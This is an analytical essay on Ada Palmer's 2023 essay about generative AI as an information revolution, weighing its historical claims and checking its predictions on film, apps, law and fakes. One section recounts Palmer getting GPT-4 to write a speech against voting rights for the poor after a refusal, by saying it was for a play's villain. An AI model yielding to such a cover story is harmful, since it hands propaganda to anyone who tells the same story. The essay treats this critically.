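# Ada Palmer's essay "We Are an Information Revolution Species" on AI

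## What does the essay argue, and why was it written?

*We are an information revolution species* (2023) is an essay of about 1,500 words by the American historian and novelist Ada Palmer. It is about generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce text, images, video, sound or code on request. Microsoft published it in the AI Anthology, a collection of invited essays on AI and human flourishing. Palmer argues that generative AI is the latest stage of an information revolution that has run for centuries. She argues that such revolutions do harm but also spread power more widely, and that how much harm they do depends on policy.

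Palmer teaches at the University of Chicago, where she studies censorship, the history of books and radical thought, mostly in the Renaissance and the Enlightenment. (The anthology calls her a professor; Palmer's *Curriculum Vitae* lists her as an associate professor since 2018.) She also wrote Terra Ignota, a series of four science fiction novels about a future of borderless nations. She was already studying information revolutions when Microsoft approached her. From 2018 she ran a three-year project on censorship from the printing press to the internet with the historian Adrian Johns and the writer Cory Doctorow. Her University of Chicago profile page, *Ada Palmer*, lists among her interests how new information technologies stimulate new forms of censorship. Little of her censorship research enters the essay, which mentions the Inquisition once, worrying about fake news. Her case for AI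 does include copyright and *Othello*, both of which she had worked on before. In 2019 she published an op-ed likening the European Union's copyright directive to the Inquisition, and in 2021 she advised a theatre on a production of *Othello*.

### The commission

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, came up with the idea for the anthology. In autumn 2022, as chair of Aether, a Microsoft committee on AI, he tried GPT-4 months before OpenAI released it. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue and respond to text. In *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing* (2023), Horvitz recalls being "awestruck" by the model but also worried about jobs, malicious users, credit for artists whose work AI systems learn from, and what happens to people's sense of themselves when they are no longer the only source of intellectual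 and artistic work.

With OpenAI's support, Horvitz invited twenty experts to try GPT-4 in confidence and write about it. He gave them case studies from his own trials of the model in education, science and medicine. He asked how GPT-4 and later models might help people to flourish, and how society should steer the technology so that humanity gets the most benefit. The contributors were unpaid, and each essay carries a disclaimer that its views are the author's own and not necessarily those of Microsoft or OpenAI. Microsoft planned to release four essays a week and finish on 26 June 2023. Palmer's essay came out in the first days. On the anthology's front page, Microsoft (2023) filed it under education and history, with the label "Empowering creation".

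Horvitz asked how AI might contribute to flourishing, not whether it would, and wrote that the questions highlight the importance of "maintaining an optimistic perspective". The trade site Maginative, in *The AI Anthology*, described the result as "an optimistic lens". Another contributor, the mathematician Terence Tao, gave the questions to GPT-4 and asked for an essay of the kind he might write. The output, which Tao posted on his blog under the heading *GPT-4 generated article*, was upbeat throughout and closed on "a brighter future for all". This small test suggests that the two questions were most likely to elicit an optimistic answer.

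Still, contributors were free to reject the premise, and some did. In *What should we want from machines?* (2023), the economist Daron Acemoglu thought it fair to question whether LLMs will help people flourish at all. He described a future in which people lose their jobs and much of their agency, and he wanted an overhaul of the technology industry. In *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (2023), Tao was more positive about the tools but called society "largely unprepared" and expected painful disruptions. In *A Generative Moment* (2023), Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, foresaw "distress, and conflict" alongside livelier things.

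So the brief probably did not dictate Palmer's optimism, though it may have had more effect on what she left out. Neither question called for a ranking of dangers, and she doesn't give one. She also doesn't discuss human extinction or humans losing control of AI, but this doesn't show whether she takes those risks seriously. She was also reacting to other discussion of AI, most of which she complains has been "doom and gloom", though she adds that fear is useful because frightened people are ready to act.

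### Twenty generations

Palmer opens by claiming that people have been living in an information revolution "for twenty generations". She does not define the term, but her examples suggest that it covers the arrival of any new way to reproduce or distribute information, usually a faster or cheaper one. Twenty generations of a little under 29 years each reach back from 2023 to about 1450, the date she gives for Gutenberg's Bibles. Her list of technologies starts somewhat earlier, with paper and woodblocks, and goes on through movable type, pamphlet networks, the telegraph, radio and television. It does not include the invention of writing. She calls information revolutions "the normal state of human life", but her evidence covers a much shorter period than the word "species" in her title suggests.

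Palmer says that none of these revolutions came all at once. Gutenberg's bulky Bibles appeared in 1450, slim pocket books forty years later, and networks of news riders and pamphleteers twenty years after that. In 1517, London printers had Luther's Ninety-Five Theses in type seventeen days after he released them in Wittenberg, while people in both cities could still remember scribes who needed six months to make one book. Palmer compares those people to adults today who remember floppy discs and dial-up. She calls ChatGPT "the latest butterfly, but also chrysalis for the next butterfly", meaning that it is one stage in a revolution that is still under way.

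The rest of the essay depends on the premise that AI is one more information revolution, like print and broadcasting. If AI differs in kind, much less of what people learned from the earlier revolutions applies to it. Palmer asserts this premise but does not argue for it. She concedes one difference, that this revolution will be faster, but says people now have one advantage, an understanding of social safety nets, which "the Gutenberg generations lacked".

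Her mock-Latin name for humanity, *homo neopublicandus*, expresses the same idea. She never explains the name, which is modelled on *Homo sapiens*, but she seems to mean the human who must always be publishing in some new way. *Neo-* is Greek for "new", and *publicandus* comes from the Latin *publicare*, "to make public". Strictly, *publicandus* means "to be made public", which would make humans the thing published. Palmer reads Latin, so the looseness is presumably part of the joke.

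### Making more, and gaining power by it

Palmer argues that when a tool makes a creative task easy, people do more of it and move on to harder tasks. She introduces this claim with a test that graduating students once had to pass on writing scripts with ink and quill. The pencil, the typewriter and the word processor replaced the quill, and her students now have time to write and learn more. Calligraphy survived as an art that people choose for its own sake. She expects AI to make the present ways of writing and grading college essays obsolete, as the typewriter did the quill.

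Palmer expects film and games to replace the college essay. Her history students often say they want to write a screenplay or describe a video game set in the period. She thinks they would rather make the film or game, but settle for describing it because only studios with enormous budgets can make one. Soon, she writes, a professional-quality game or a full-length movie may be no harder to create than a college essay. Her most precise forecast is that students in a Shakespeare class "five years from now" (2028) could direct three versions of a scene and have AI produce the video with different sets, costumes and direction. She wants as many filmed *Othellos* as there are students eager to study the play. She also expects people to make apps for their own use rather than to sell, much as they print photographs to decorate a wall.

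Palmer's argument rests on the psychological claim that people who hear tales want to tell their own, and people who watch films want to answer with "sound and motion". On this view, cost holds them back, so lower costs should lead to much more creative work. This is plausible for the students she describes, who came to her with projects in mind, but she gives no evidence of how common such students are. A student who writes an essay only because a course requires it may use the same AI tool to do less work.

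Palmer predicts that every target of injustice will soon be able to make a Hollywood-quality documentary about it without a famous filmmaker. She calls this the "democratization of expression", in which ordinary people gain the power to create and publish in a medium that used to belong to a few. She argues that democratizing expression "always aids the democratization of power", and she credits new information technologies with enabling the Reformation, the Enlightenment, the American Revolution, the suffragettes' successes, the civil rights movement and the Arab Spring.

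"Always" is a strong word for Palmer's list, because she counts every movement on it as a leap in freedom and democracy. The list therefore cannot show whether movements hostile to freedom gained as much from the same tools. A weaker rule, that wider expression often helps powerless people organise, would need less proof and still give her most of what she wants, but it would not support her confidence in extending the rule to AI. Palmer also does not discuss how the documentary in her example would find an audience. A victim of injustice who can make a fine film still needs people to watch it, and if everyone can make one, attention becomes scarce.

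### Lost livelihoods and the leaky cup

Palmer says that AI does threaten the livelihoods of people who make apps, since it could let anyone make one. Earlier information revolutions threatened scribes, quill-makers, typists and professional photographers, who needed retraining, new forms of their old work, and public support if they lost income. She argues that societies now know this in advance and can plan the transition.

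Palmer does not distinguish between workers who could keep their profession by using a new technology and those who could not. Accountants adopted the digital spreadsheet, which did in seconds what had taken them weeks, and remained accountants. Quill-makers could not save their trade this way. For law, she expects something like the accountants' outcome. If an AI can pass the written bar exam, everyone gains access to that level of legal information, lawyers learn to compile documents quickly with AI help, and a poor client pays for one hour of a lawyer's time instead of ten. This clearly helps the client, but lawyers would need ten times as many clients to keep the same number of paid hours on such work, and Palmer does not say whether she expects that many.

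Palmer argues that artists and writers, whom people fear AI will starve, are starving already because the copyright system is broken and mainly serves monopolies. She says that practically all actors already struggle and work second jobs, and that most of the profit from a hit song goes to stockholders, not the musician. Her case about artists rests on comparing this to pouring a precious drink into a leaky cup, where the sensible response is to "fix the cup, not fear the elixir". The cup stands for the arrangements that decide who gets paid, and the elixir for AI. The fixes she suggests are changes to copyright practice, income support and a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone.

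The comparison is fair about blame. Generative AI was not the reason an actor could not live on acting in 2022, and banning it would not have raised the actor's pay. But the comparison also depends on the assumption that what goes into the cup does not affect the size of the leak. If AI lowers the price of illustration or voice work because buyers can get a substitute for almost nothing, it adds a loss of its own, and a perfect copyright system might not make up for it. Even someone who fully agrees that the cup is at fault could want to mend it before pouring. Palmer asks for wise planning to make the rollout "kind" but never considers whether the rollout should wait.

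Acemoglu, writing under the same brief, agrees with Palmer that the outcome is open and depends on choices, but he places part of the fault in the technology itself. Palmer says the dangers do not lie in the technologies, so she looks for remedies in the institutions around them. Acemoglu thinks developers have optimised LLMs for automation and for sounding authoritative. He wants them to build something closer to a personalised Wikipedia that sets out conflicting findings and leaves decisions to the user. If he is right, better safety nets and copyright law would compensate people for a harm that different engineering could have reduced.

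### Fakes, and a trial of two models

Palmer is most reassuring about disinformation. She writes that Shakespeare feared fake news in 1600, as did the Inquisition before him and the revolutionary leaders of America and France after him. In 1835 *The New York Sun* ran false reports of men on the moon. Palmer argues that each new medium made fakes more plausible, and that each time people learned to see through them. She suggests that readers watch an old commercial or listen to an old radio advertisement and notice how transparent it seems, and she calls "your chuckle" a defense against disinformation.

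The test is limited to fakes that people have already detected, so it leaves out any that still fool them. It also doesn't account for how long people take to learn. Audiences today may find the propaganda of the world wars clunky, as Palmer says, but that didn't help the people who believed it during the wars. To support her argument about AI, she needs evidence that people learn quickly enough to prevent serious damage, and an old advertisement can't provide that.

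Palmer used her early access to GPT-4 to test a related danger, the use of AI to write propaganda. She asked GPT-3.5 for a speech in favour of taking the vote away from the poor, and it wrote one. GPT-4 refused the same request and remarked that voting protects against tyranny. She then told GPT-4 that the speech was for the villain of a play that would end by supporting voting rights, and it wrote the speech and wished her luck. Palmer sees this as a sign of progress. She imagines later versions that ask to see an outline of the play first, or that add speeches for the heroes persuasive enough to make a real propagandist reconsider. She concludes that each generation of ChatGPT has given better answers on civil rights, and that "we're doing okay with this, better than okay".

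That is a lot to draw from one request on one topic. Palmer compared only two models, which is too few to establish a trend across generations. She also reports one answer to each prompt, though such systems vary. The geophysicist Marcia McNutt, who also compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 for the anthology, noted in *Primed for disappointment* that the model can be inconsistent and that even identical queries return somewhat different wording. McNutt did see a large improvement between the versions, but in factual accuracy. GPT-3.5 had awarded some of her colleagues medals they never won, and GPT-4 did not. This is little evidence of how either model handles a harmful request. The plainest result of Palmer's trial is the less comforting one, that a short cover story was enough to get the speech, and a propagandist could have told the same story.

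### Predictions, recommendations and assumptions

Palmer ends by saying that "policy is everything" and that the only sure road to dystopia is for people to believe it unavoidable and so fail to try for something better. Her claim is that a good outcome depends on effort, and fatalism removes that effort. She is not saying that hope guarantees a good outcome, or that fatalism is the only road to a bad one. Her argument against giving up works, and it would work equally well for someone far more worried about AI than she is.

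The essay moves between forecast, advice and premise without marking the changes, often within a paragraph. The table separates them.

| Subject | What Palmer predicts | What she recommends | What she assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative work | Students direct AI-made scenes by 2028; films, games and apps "soon" become easy to make | Nothing specific | Many people want to create, and cost is what stops them |
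| Political power | Targets of injustice make their own professional-quality documentaries | Nothing specific | Wider expression always helps to spread power |
| Jobs | App-makers and others lose income; lawyers serve poor clients in a tenth of the time | Safety nets, retraining, planned transitions | Societies that understand safety nets will build them in time |
| Artists' pay | Artists stay poor if nobody mends the system | New copyright practice, income support or UBI | The main fault lies in copyright and monopoly, not in AI |
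| Fakes | People learn to see through AI fakes, as they did with older ones | Nothing specific | The learning comes fast enough |
| Misuse of chatbots | Later models become harder to trick | Nothing specific | Developers continue to improve the safeguards |

Palmer's concrete proposals are all economic. For fakes, chatbots that write propaganda, and the spread of political power, she relies on public learning, the developers, and the historical pattern. This seems inconsistent with her statement that "policy is everything". Even the economic proposals are brief. She does not say who should pay for the safety nets, how large a basic income should be, or whether copyright should give artists more control over their work or the public more freedom to use it.

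The essay's argument seems to depend most on its assumption about safety nets. "We know we need them, how to make them," Palmer writes, and she treats this knowledge as the great advantage of the present over Gutenberg's time. But a society can know how to build a safety net and still not vote to fund one. By her own account, the cup was leaking long before ChatGPT, and societies that already had this knowledge had not mended it.

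## How well does the history support the comparison with AI?

Palmer had a theory of information revolutions before the anthology existed. In Clearer Thinking's *Content moderation and its dis-content-moderators* (2022), she told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg that all such revolutions share a new way of reproducing or distributing information and a lack of controls designed for it. Governments and local elites build up their controls over an old medium slowly, and a new medium arrives before controls for it exist.

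In Palmer's account, each revolution contains many smaller ones. She has used the e-book as an example more than once. It existed as soon as someone typed a book on a computer, but people couldn't buy one for decades because nobody had a good way to sell it. Printing had likewise existed for decades before Europe had professional pamphleteers and networks to carry their work. She compares that step to the arrival of the internet in ordinary homes.

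### The Early Adopter effect

Palmer and some fellow historians describe an "Early Adopter effect". The first users of a new medium have to spend money on it, or at least time learning it. People shut out of the old medium have much more reason to do this than people it serves well, so they adopt the new one first, and for a while their voices are unusually prominent.

Palmer's fullest example is the mimeograph, a cheap duplicating machine of the mid-20th century. Typesetting a newsletter made sense only for a thousand copies or more, but with a mimeograph someone at home could run off a hundred and mail them. Its users included tropical fish hobbyists, Star Trek fans, speakers of minority languages, and gay and lesbian groups whose notices newspapers would not print. Civil rights organisers used it for posters and flyers, and the Ku Klux Klan used it for a newsletter that its members could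 hardly ask a post office to copy. Palmer credits her Chicago colleague Kathleen Belew with noticing in these machines the pattern that Palmer and others had seen in pamphlets. Authorities in the 16th century were good at controlling who could preach, but pamphlets let people spread their views without preaching.

Next, people who are used to hearing only approved voices become afraid when they hear unapproved ones, and many call for censorship. Some organisations exploit this fear. Palmer's example is the Stationers' Company, the London book trade's guild, which stirred up anxiety about Catholic pamphlets in the early 17th century and then proposed a system of censorship that it would be paid to run.

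This theory is more sober than the one in the essay. It predicts that a new medium will strengthen groups that made powerful people uncomfortable, whether or not those groups deserve it. Palmer wrote the essay ten months later, keeping the civil rights movement as an example but leaving out the Klan.

The theory fits AI only loosely. Anyone who can type a question can use a chatbot, so silenced groups had no special reason to adopt chatbots before everyone else. AI companies also had controls in place from the start. GPT-4 refused Palmer's first request for propaganda, whereas a printing press could not refuse a job. Palmer got past this control with a cover story, and people who download a model and run it themselves can escape the company's supervision. Still, a company that can monitor and refuse each use of its chatbot has a kind of power over expression that 16th-century censors had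 over sermons but not over pamphlets.

### How long print took

Palmer gave a fuller timetable in another podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird* (March 2026). She said the press arrived in 1450, but printers did not make money until the 1490s because they had mass-produced books and no network for selling them. Venice helped because a printer there could give ten Bibles to each of thirty ships' captains bound for thirty cities. Book fairs also helped, since a printer could bring a thousand copies of one book and go home with five copies each of two hundred others. Pamphlets and printed news came in the 1510s, newspapers followed, and print continued to disrupt Europe for 150 years.

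Palmer likewise sees personal computers, the internet, phones, social media and now LLMs as "deeper penetration of one tech revolution". If we count from the electronic computers of the 1940s, ChatGPT appeared about halfway through an equivalent 150-year period.

Palmer also told Patel that history has always moved fast. She said that people in 1506 were nostalgic for 1490, and that earlier centuries look slow to us because of textbooks and the strategy game *Civilization*, in which a turn lasts fifty years in antiquity and one year in modern times. If she is right, today's feeling of upheaval is poor evidence that AI differs in kind from what came before.

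But AI has not faced the delay that, in Palmer's account, slowed print. Printers waited decades for ships, fairs and bookshops, which gave early modern Europe time to adjust. OpenAI released ChatGPT to a public that already had browsers and internet connections. Her account therefore suggests that this revolution could be faster by decades, which leaves much less time to build the safety nets she is counting on.

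### Three facts that need correcting

The surviving evidence is against the essay's claim that Luther's Theses were in print in London within seventeen days. Jane Haslam, writing for the London Library, counts three known editions from 1517, printed in Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel. The traditional story of rapid spread is about Germany, where the Theses were reputedly known everywhere within a fortnight, according to Cambridge University Library. Meyer (1958), in *Henry VIII Burns Luther's Books, 12 May 1521*, writes that Luther's name was unknown in England when he posted the Theses. Meyer cites a letter of 5 March 1518, four months later, in which Erasmus sent a copy to Thomas More. Durham Priory's *Luther at Durham* (2017) dates the first real arrival of Luther's writings in England to 1519.

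Palmer's 2026 version is more careful. She told Patel only that a printed pamphlet could get from Wittenberg to London in seventeen days, and Patel tied the figure to the Theses in his introduction. The error barely weakens her argument, because printers in three towns probably had the Theses out within two weeks, which is fast enough to support her contrast with the slow work of scribes. The English case does qualify her argument, though, because Luther's ideas took a year or more to make much impression there, even though a pamphlet could cross Europe in weeks.

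Palmer's second error, which does not weaken her argument, is to say that *Time* declared Gutenberg its Man of the Millennium in 2000. In its issue of 31 December 1999, *Time* named Albert Einstein its Person of the Century and Gutenberg the most important person of the 15th century (Time, 1999). The A&E Network, an American broadcaster, named Gutenberg Man of the Millennium, according to the International Gutenberg Society's *Johannes Gutenberg*. *Time* did credit him with "a yet unfinished information revolution", which is close to Palmer's own thesis and would have supported her argument better than the title.

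The third error is more serious, although it comes from the 2026 interview and not from the essay. Palmer told Patel that Gutenberg printed 300 Bibles, sold seven of them in his small home town and went bankrupt, and that the bank which seized his press went bankrupt too. In *The Gutenberg Bible, 550 Years after Gutenberg*, the historian of printing Eric White (2018) cites a letter of 1455 by the future Pope Pius II, who had heard that there were 158 or perhaps 180 copies and that they were selling quickly. According to History of Information's *Enea Piccolomini Reports "The Sale of a Printed Bible"*, he reported that every copy had been sold. White traces 64 copies, some only from fragments, and finds signs of early owners as far apart as England, Spain, Sweden and Hungary. Most of the first owners were monasteries and churches. In the University of Oxford's *The Gutenberg Bible*, Paul Needham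 and White add that the printers enlarged the edition partway through production, which suggests that they expected to sell far more than seven copies.

Gutenberg's backer, Johann Fust, sued him in 1455 over large loans. But Fust then ran a successful press with Gutenberg's former assistant, Peter Schoeffer, according to The Morgan, a library and museum in New York. The International Gutenberg Society calls the view that Gutenberg was left bankrupt and died poor "long outdated".

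Palmer's account of the trade as a whole is better supported. Printing needed a great deal of money up front, many early printers failed, and those who lasted tended to have official customers. Princeton University Library's *Epilogue* notes that some shops closed after a single edition. It also describes the craft as already successful by 1470, with several hundred editions printed, and counts about 28,000 more surviving editions from the next thirty years. So printing was a risky business for decades, but some printers made a profit long before the 1490s. Palmer's general point that an invention can exist for years before most people feel its effects still holds, but her best story for it does not, and forty years is not a reliable measure of how long societies have to prepare.

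### Does wider expression always spread power?

The larger problem is that the rule Palmer draws from this history, that democratizing expression "always aids the democratization of power", conflicts with her own Early Adopter effect. The mimeograph widened expression for both the civil rights movement and the Klan. It helped the movement to organise, and the movement won equal legal rights for millions of people. It also helped the Klan, which used terror to keep Black Americans from exercising such rights.

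The Reformation, the first movement on her list, is also a mixed case. Many rebels in the German peasants' revolt of 1524 to 1526 looked to Luther for leadership, but he opposed them, as The Irish Catholic's *Reformation 500* recounts. The princes crushed the revolt. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, so an early result of the pamphlet war was to give rulers more say over their subjects' religion. Religious wars continued for almost another century, and the last and worst of them, the Thirty Years' War, killed millions. Printing was one of several causes, but if Palmer credits it with the Reformation's gains in freedom, she should also count its part in the wars.

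Witch-hunting is a harder case for her, because print helped to spread the persecution. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000. Belief in witches was much older, but medieval authorities had mostly tolerated suspects. In 1487 the friar Heinrich Kramer published *Malleus maleficarum*, a manual that presented witches as a satanic conspiracy and taught magistrates how to try them. Printers issued thirteen more editions by 1520. Across 553 Central European cities between 1400 and 1679, trials tended to begin after presses had printed such manuals, and trials in one city made trials nearby more likely. This does not prove that the books caused the trials, since printers may have published where interest was already high, and bad harvests, weak courts and religious rivalry also played a part. Still, print spread the theory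 of a satanic conspiracy well beyond the theologians and inquisitors who had known it before.

Kramer even fits the Early Adopter effect, because the old system had held him back. Church authorities had obstructed his campaigns against witches, and he promoted the book partly as a rebuke to them. Print helped him reach the princes and law courts he wanted, and the people accused of witchcraft suffered for it.

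Later events have also weakened Palmer's most recent example. She told Patel that mobile phones enabled the Arab Spring in exactly the way pamphlets enabled the Reformation. Protesters brought down governments in 2011, but the Egyptian army took power back two years later, and Libya, Syria and Yemen fell into civil war. Tunisia built a democracy, but in 2021 its president suspended parliament and began to rule by decree. Phones helped people gather and be heard, but did much less to help them build institutions that could hold power afterwards.

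Palmer could reply that she means the long run. Ordinary people in many countries have far more power than they had in 1450, and it is hard to imagine that happening without print. But schooling, wealth and the organisation of labour changed too, so the long-run record can't show how much of the change was due to media. It also offers little guidance on how to handle AI in the next twenty years. A story Palmer told Patel illustrates the difficulty. Petrarch and his followers filled libraries with Roman classics to raise virtuous rulers, but the princes who grew up on those books fought bigger and nastier wars than before. The libraries did help science and medicine, but centuries later and in ways Petrarch had not planned.

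Acemoglu offers a more useful account of when people gain from new technology. He agrees that new communication technologies helped democratic participation in the first eight decades of the 20th century, when new technologies also created new tasks for workers and the benefits of growth were widely shared. He thinks more recent digital tools, including industrial robots, office software and social media algorithms, have increased inequality. In his account, whether people gain depends on what a technology is built to do and who has the power to direct it.

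### Is AI a medium at all?

Palmer's definition covers only the reproduction and distribution of information, but a chatbot also composes new text. The best defence of her comparison comes from Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. They argue that large models are a new way for people to use information that other people have produced, as writing, print and internet search were, and that it is a mistake to think of them as intelligent agents. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one usable number, and a large model does something similar with an enormous body of text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

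This supports Palmer less than it first appears to. Farrell and colleagues group AI with markets and bureaucracies as well as print, and a bureaucracy does not usually give ordinary people a voice. They warn that centralised ownership of the models may let the owners take the benefits and leave other people worse off. They also point out that it took long, deliberate effort to build the institutions that restrained earlier technologies, such as libel law and peer review for print. That supports Palmer's view that policy matters greatly, but it is also a reason to doubt that a new medium will spread power by itself.

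The historian Yuval Noah Harari had taken the opposite view of AI in *Nexus* (2024). A printing press cannot write a book or choose which one to print, whereas Harari argues that AI can make decisions and create ideas by itself.

Events have favoured Harari on this point. Farrell and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that AI systems were still very far from the human ability to build new models of the world and act on them, and that making large models bigger would not turn them into agents. By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades, and agents built on large models were carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Farrell and colleagues did expect large models to find connections that nobody had noticed. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so even if an AI system's proof can be described as a recombination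 of that work, this no longer shows that the system is a medium rather than an author.

AI can still be a medium in some uses. When a student directs an AI-made scene from *Othello*, AI supplies the means to express what the student has in mind, much as the mimeograph did for the newsletter writers. Palmer's history is a reasonable guide to who may benefit from such uses and what the authorities will fear. It is a much poorer guide to AI agents that choose their own steps towards a goal, because none of her earlier technologies could do that. In Fix The News' *The Long History of AI*, Palmer also discusses AI in the light of four centuries of argument over souls, slaves and robots, and that history may be more relevant to AI agents.

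## Which of its predictions have come true?

Palmer put a date on only one of her predictions. She expected most of the others "soon" or gave no time at all.

| Prediction | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students direct AI-made video of Shakespeare scenes | 2028 | True by 2025, for short clips |
| A full-length film is no harder to make than a college essay | "Soon" | Not yet: cheap, but still weeks or months of work |
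| The same for a professional-quality game | "Soon" | Probably not yet, though small games are easy |
| People get apps made for their own use | "Soon" | True for simple apps |
| Every target of injustice can make a Hollywood-quality documentary | "Soon" | A few cheap attempts, not of that quality |
| Workers adapt to AI as accountants did to the spreadsheet | None | Unsettled, with early signs of harm to young workers |
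| A poor client needs one hour of a lawyer's time, not ten | "Next generation" | Too early to judge |
| People learn to see through AI fakes | None | Practice helps, but most people do little better than guess |
| Chatbots become harder to trick | None | True of the most dangerous requests |
| Societies prepare for the disruption | None | Some protection for actors and authors, little new income support |

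### Films, games and apps

The Shakespeare prediction came true about three years early. Pam Amendola, an English teacher in Georgia, had her high school seniors animate scenes from *Macbeth* with Google's video generator Veo 3, according to Education Week's *‘Tomorrow and Tomorrow and Tomorrow’ Is Now Here* (2025). She had run the project with cruder tools the year before. Apple's lesson plan *Using GenAI to Understand Shakespeare* is even closer to what Palmer imagined, since students remake an assigned scene and compare different versions of the play. Others have used AI video to teach history, Palmer's own subject. In SIGGRAPH's *Rethinking Filmmaking Education Through Generative AI* (2026), Anthony Giacchino describes a course on a historical problem. When it began, neither he nor most of the students were experts in the tools.

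Palmer thought AI would release a creative urge that cost had held back. Amendola's motive fits this poorly, because Amendola wanted to interest students who "shut down" when they heard the word Shakespeare. But a Chinese student's story suggests that an assignment can sometimes create the urge. Tian (2026), in *只用上千元和20天，这三位学生用AI做出了一部拿奖短片*, profiles Lin Shihua, who made his first AI film in 2025 because a course required one. The film won a national prize, and he and his roommates went from playing video games to making AI films together.

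Lin and two other students later made *Kite*, a five-minute film about competitive parents, in about twenty days for around 1,000 yuan (roughly $140). It won a prize in July 2026, though the contest was run by Kling, whose video generator they had used. The hardest shots, which filled at least 30% of the film, showed faces losing and regaining their features, and the early attempts kept coming out deformed.

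Short films can be quicker than that. In July 2026 more than a hundred Chinese students competed in pairs to make one in a single day, which is about as much effort as a college essay takes. But people at the event told Beijing News (*八小时极限挑战*, 2026) that long, coherent films were still difficult to make. One contestant found that the model sometimes produced illogical images however she changed the prompt, so she had to start again with a different idea. Staff at East Carolina University who were making a literature video got different results from identical prompts, so they had to keep trying until the clips matched (ECU, *AI Video Project*, 2026).

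Making a full-length film with AI no longer takes much money, but it still takes a lot of time. Ash and Pooya Koosha made *Dreams of Violets*, a 75-minute drama about Iran's crackdown on protesters in January 2026, in two months for less than $2,000, according to *“Dreams of Violets” to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival*, a press release from their own studio, Fountain 0. That sum can hardly include a normal wage for the two brothers. A Chinese crew of five needed 48 days to make a feature, according to China Daily's *Five-person crew completes AI feature in 48 days* (2026). Even a short film can take weeks. Kévin Mendiboure worked on *Catacombs* for 242 hours, according to Dean's *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (2026).

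The most ambitious example is *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film that opened in Los Angeles in December 2026. Generative AI made every image in it, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026). But people supplied the voices and music, and the director, Zack London, says his team worked 60-hour weeks for a year. *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026) puts the crew at about 31. That is small for a cinema release, but if all of them worked those hours all year, the film took more than 90,000 hours of work, far more than a college essay takes.

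The cheap features also fall short of "professional quality" so far. On Rotten Tomatoes' *Dreams of Violets* page, *Variety*'s critic Owen Gleiberman calls the film "mostly a bust" as a movie, but something more as a showreel for AI. In *Dreams of Violets Creators on How Their AI-Generated Film Was Made*, Ash Koosha told Rotten Tomatoes that the tools have a long way to go in composition and movement. These limits may not last. *AI Odyssey film made for thousands drops* (Basir, 2026) reports that the same studio announced a 135-minute *Odyssey* film a month after its first premiere, again for thousands of dollars. Learning how to make these films is also getting cheaper. *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How* (Patton, 2026) describes a free course that shares the prompts behind AI features.

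*Dreams of Violets* is also the best test of Palmer's prediction about documentaries. Iran prosecuted the Koosha brothers for playing in a band, and they went into exile. They could not have filmed safely in Tehran, and Ash Koosha doubts that anyone would have financed a film there. So AI let victims of an injustice make a film about it that they otherwise could not have made. But the film is a drama, although it draws on real footage and reporting. Cheap AI video helps people tell their story, but it cannot provide the proof that a documentary needs to expose an injustice.

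Victims of injustice also still need an audience. Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, reports strong resistance to AI-made films among younger viewers. London already had a following on YouTube, which most victims of injustice lack.

Palmer's prediction about apps has come true most clearly, and almost exactly as she made it. In February 2025, less than two years after she wrote, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, who is not a programmer, described making what he called "software for one", including an app that suggested what to pack for his son's lunch from a photograph of the fridge. The tools for making such apps were free to try, and full access cost around $20 a month.

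Apps that hold other people's data are riskier, because an amateur may not notice a security flaw. Semafor reported in May 2025 that 170 of 1,645 apps built with Lovable, a popular tool, let outsiders reach personal information. Games fall somewhere between apps and films. In early 2025 the programmer Pieter Levels, who had never made a game, built a simple online flight simulator in about three hours by describing what he wanted to an AI system. A professional-quality game also needs art, story and many hours of testing by players, so it probably still takes far more work than an essay.

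### Accountants, lawyers and young programmers

Palmer's spreadsheet precedent holds for accountants, but she does not mention the bookkeepers and accounting clerks who had done much of the routine calculation. The NPR *Planet Money* episode *Spreadsheets!* (2015) reported that the United States had lost about 400,000 jobs for bookkeepers and accounting clerks since 1980 and gained about 600,000 for accountants.

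These figures support some optimism, since there were 200,000 more jobs in total, but they don't show that the clerks who lost jobs got the new ones. Accountants usually need a degree, which clerks often don't have, so a clerk who lost a job at fifty was unlikely to benefit from the new demand. The spreadsheet was also only one cause of these changes. Other accounting software replaced clerks too, and a growing economy with more complicated rules needed more accountants. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects these trends to continue, with 6% fewer clerks and 5% more accountants and auditors in 2034 than in 2024.

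Palmer's example from law depends on how many new clients appear. Suppose 1,000 clients each need a document that takes ten hours, and lawyers charge $300 an hour. That makes 10,000 hours of work, at $3,000 per client. If AI cuts the job to one hour, each client pays $300, and the same 1,000 clients provide only 1,000 hours of work. Even if the lower price attracts three times as many clients, lawyers still lose 70% of the hours, and they would need ten times as many clients to get back to 10,000.

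A tenfold increase is conceivable for poor clients. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans got no help, or too little, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. But many of them could not pay $300 either, and a company that needs fifty contracts a year will not order five hundred because they are cheaper. Lawyers as a whole could therefore lose work even while poor people get much more legal help. Giving everyone "Bar Exam level information" also carries a risk. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected hundreds of court cases in which people filed material that AI had invented, many of them representing themselves.

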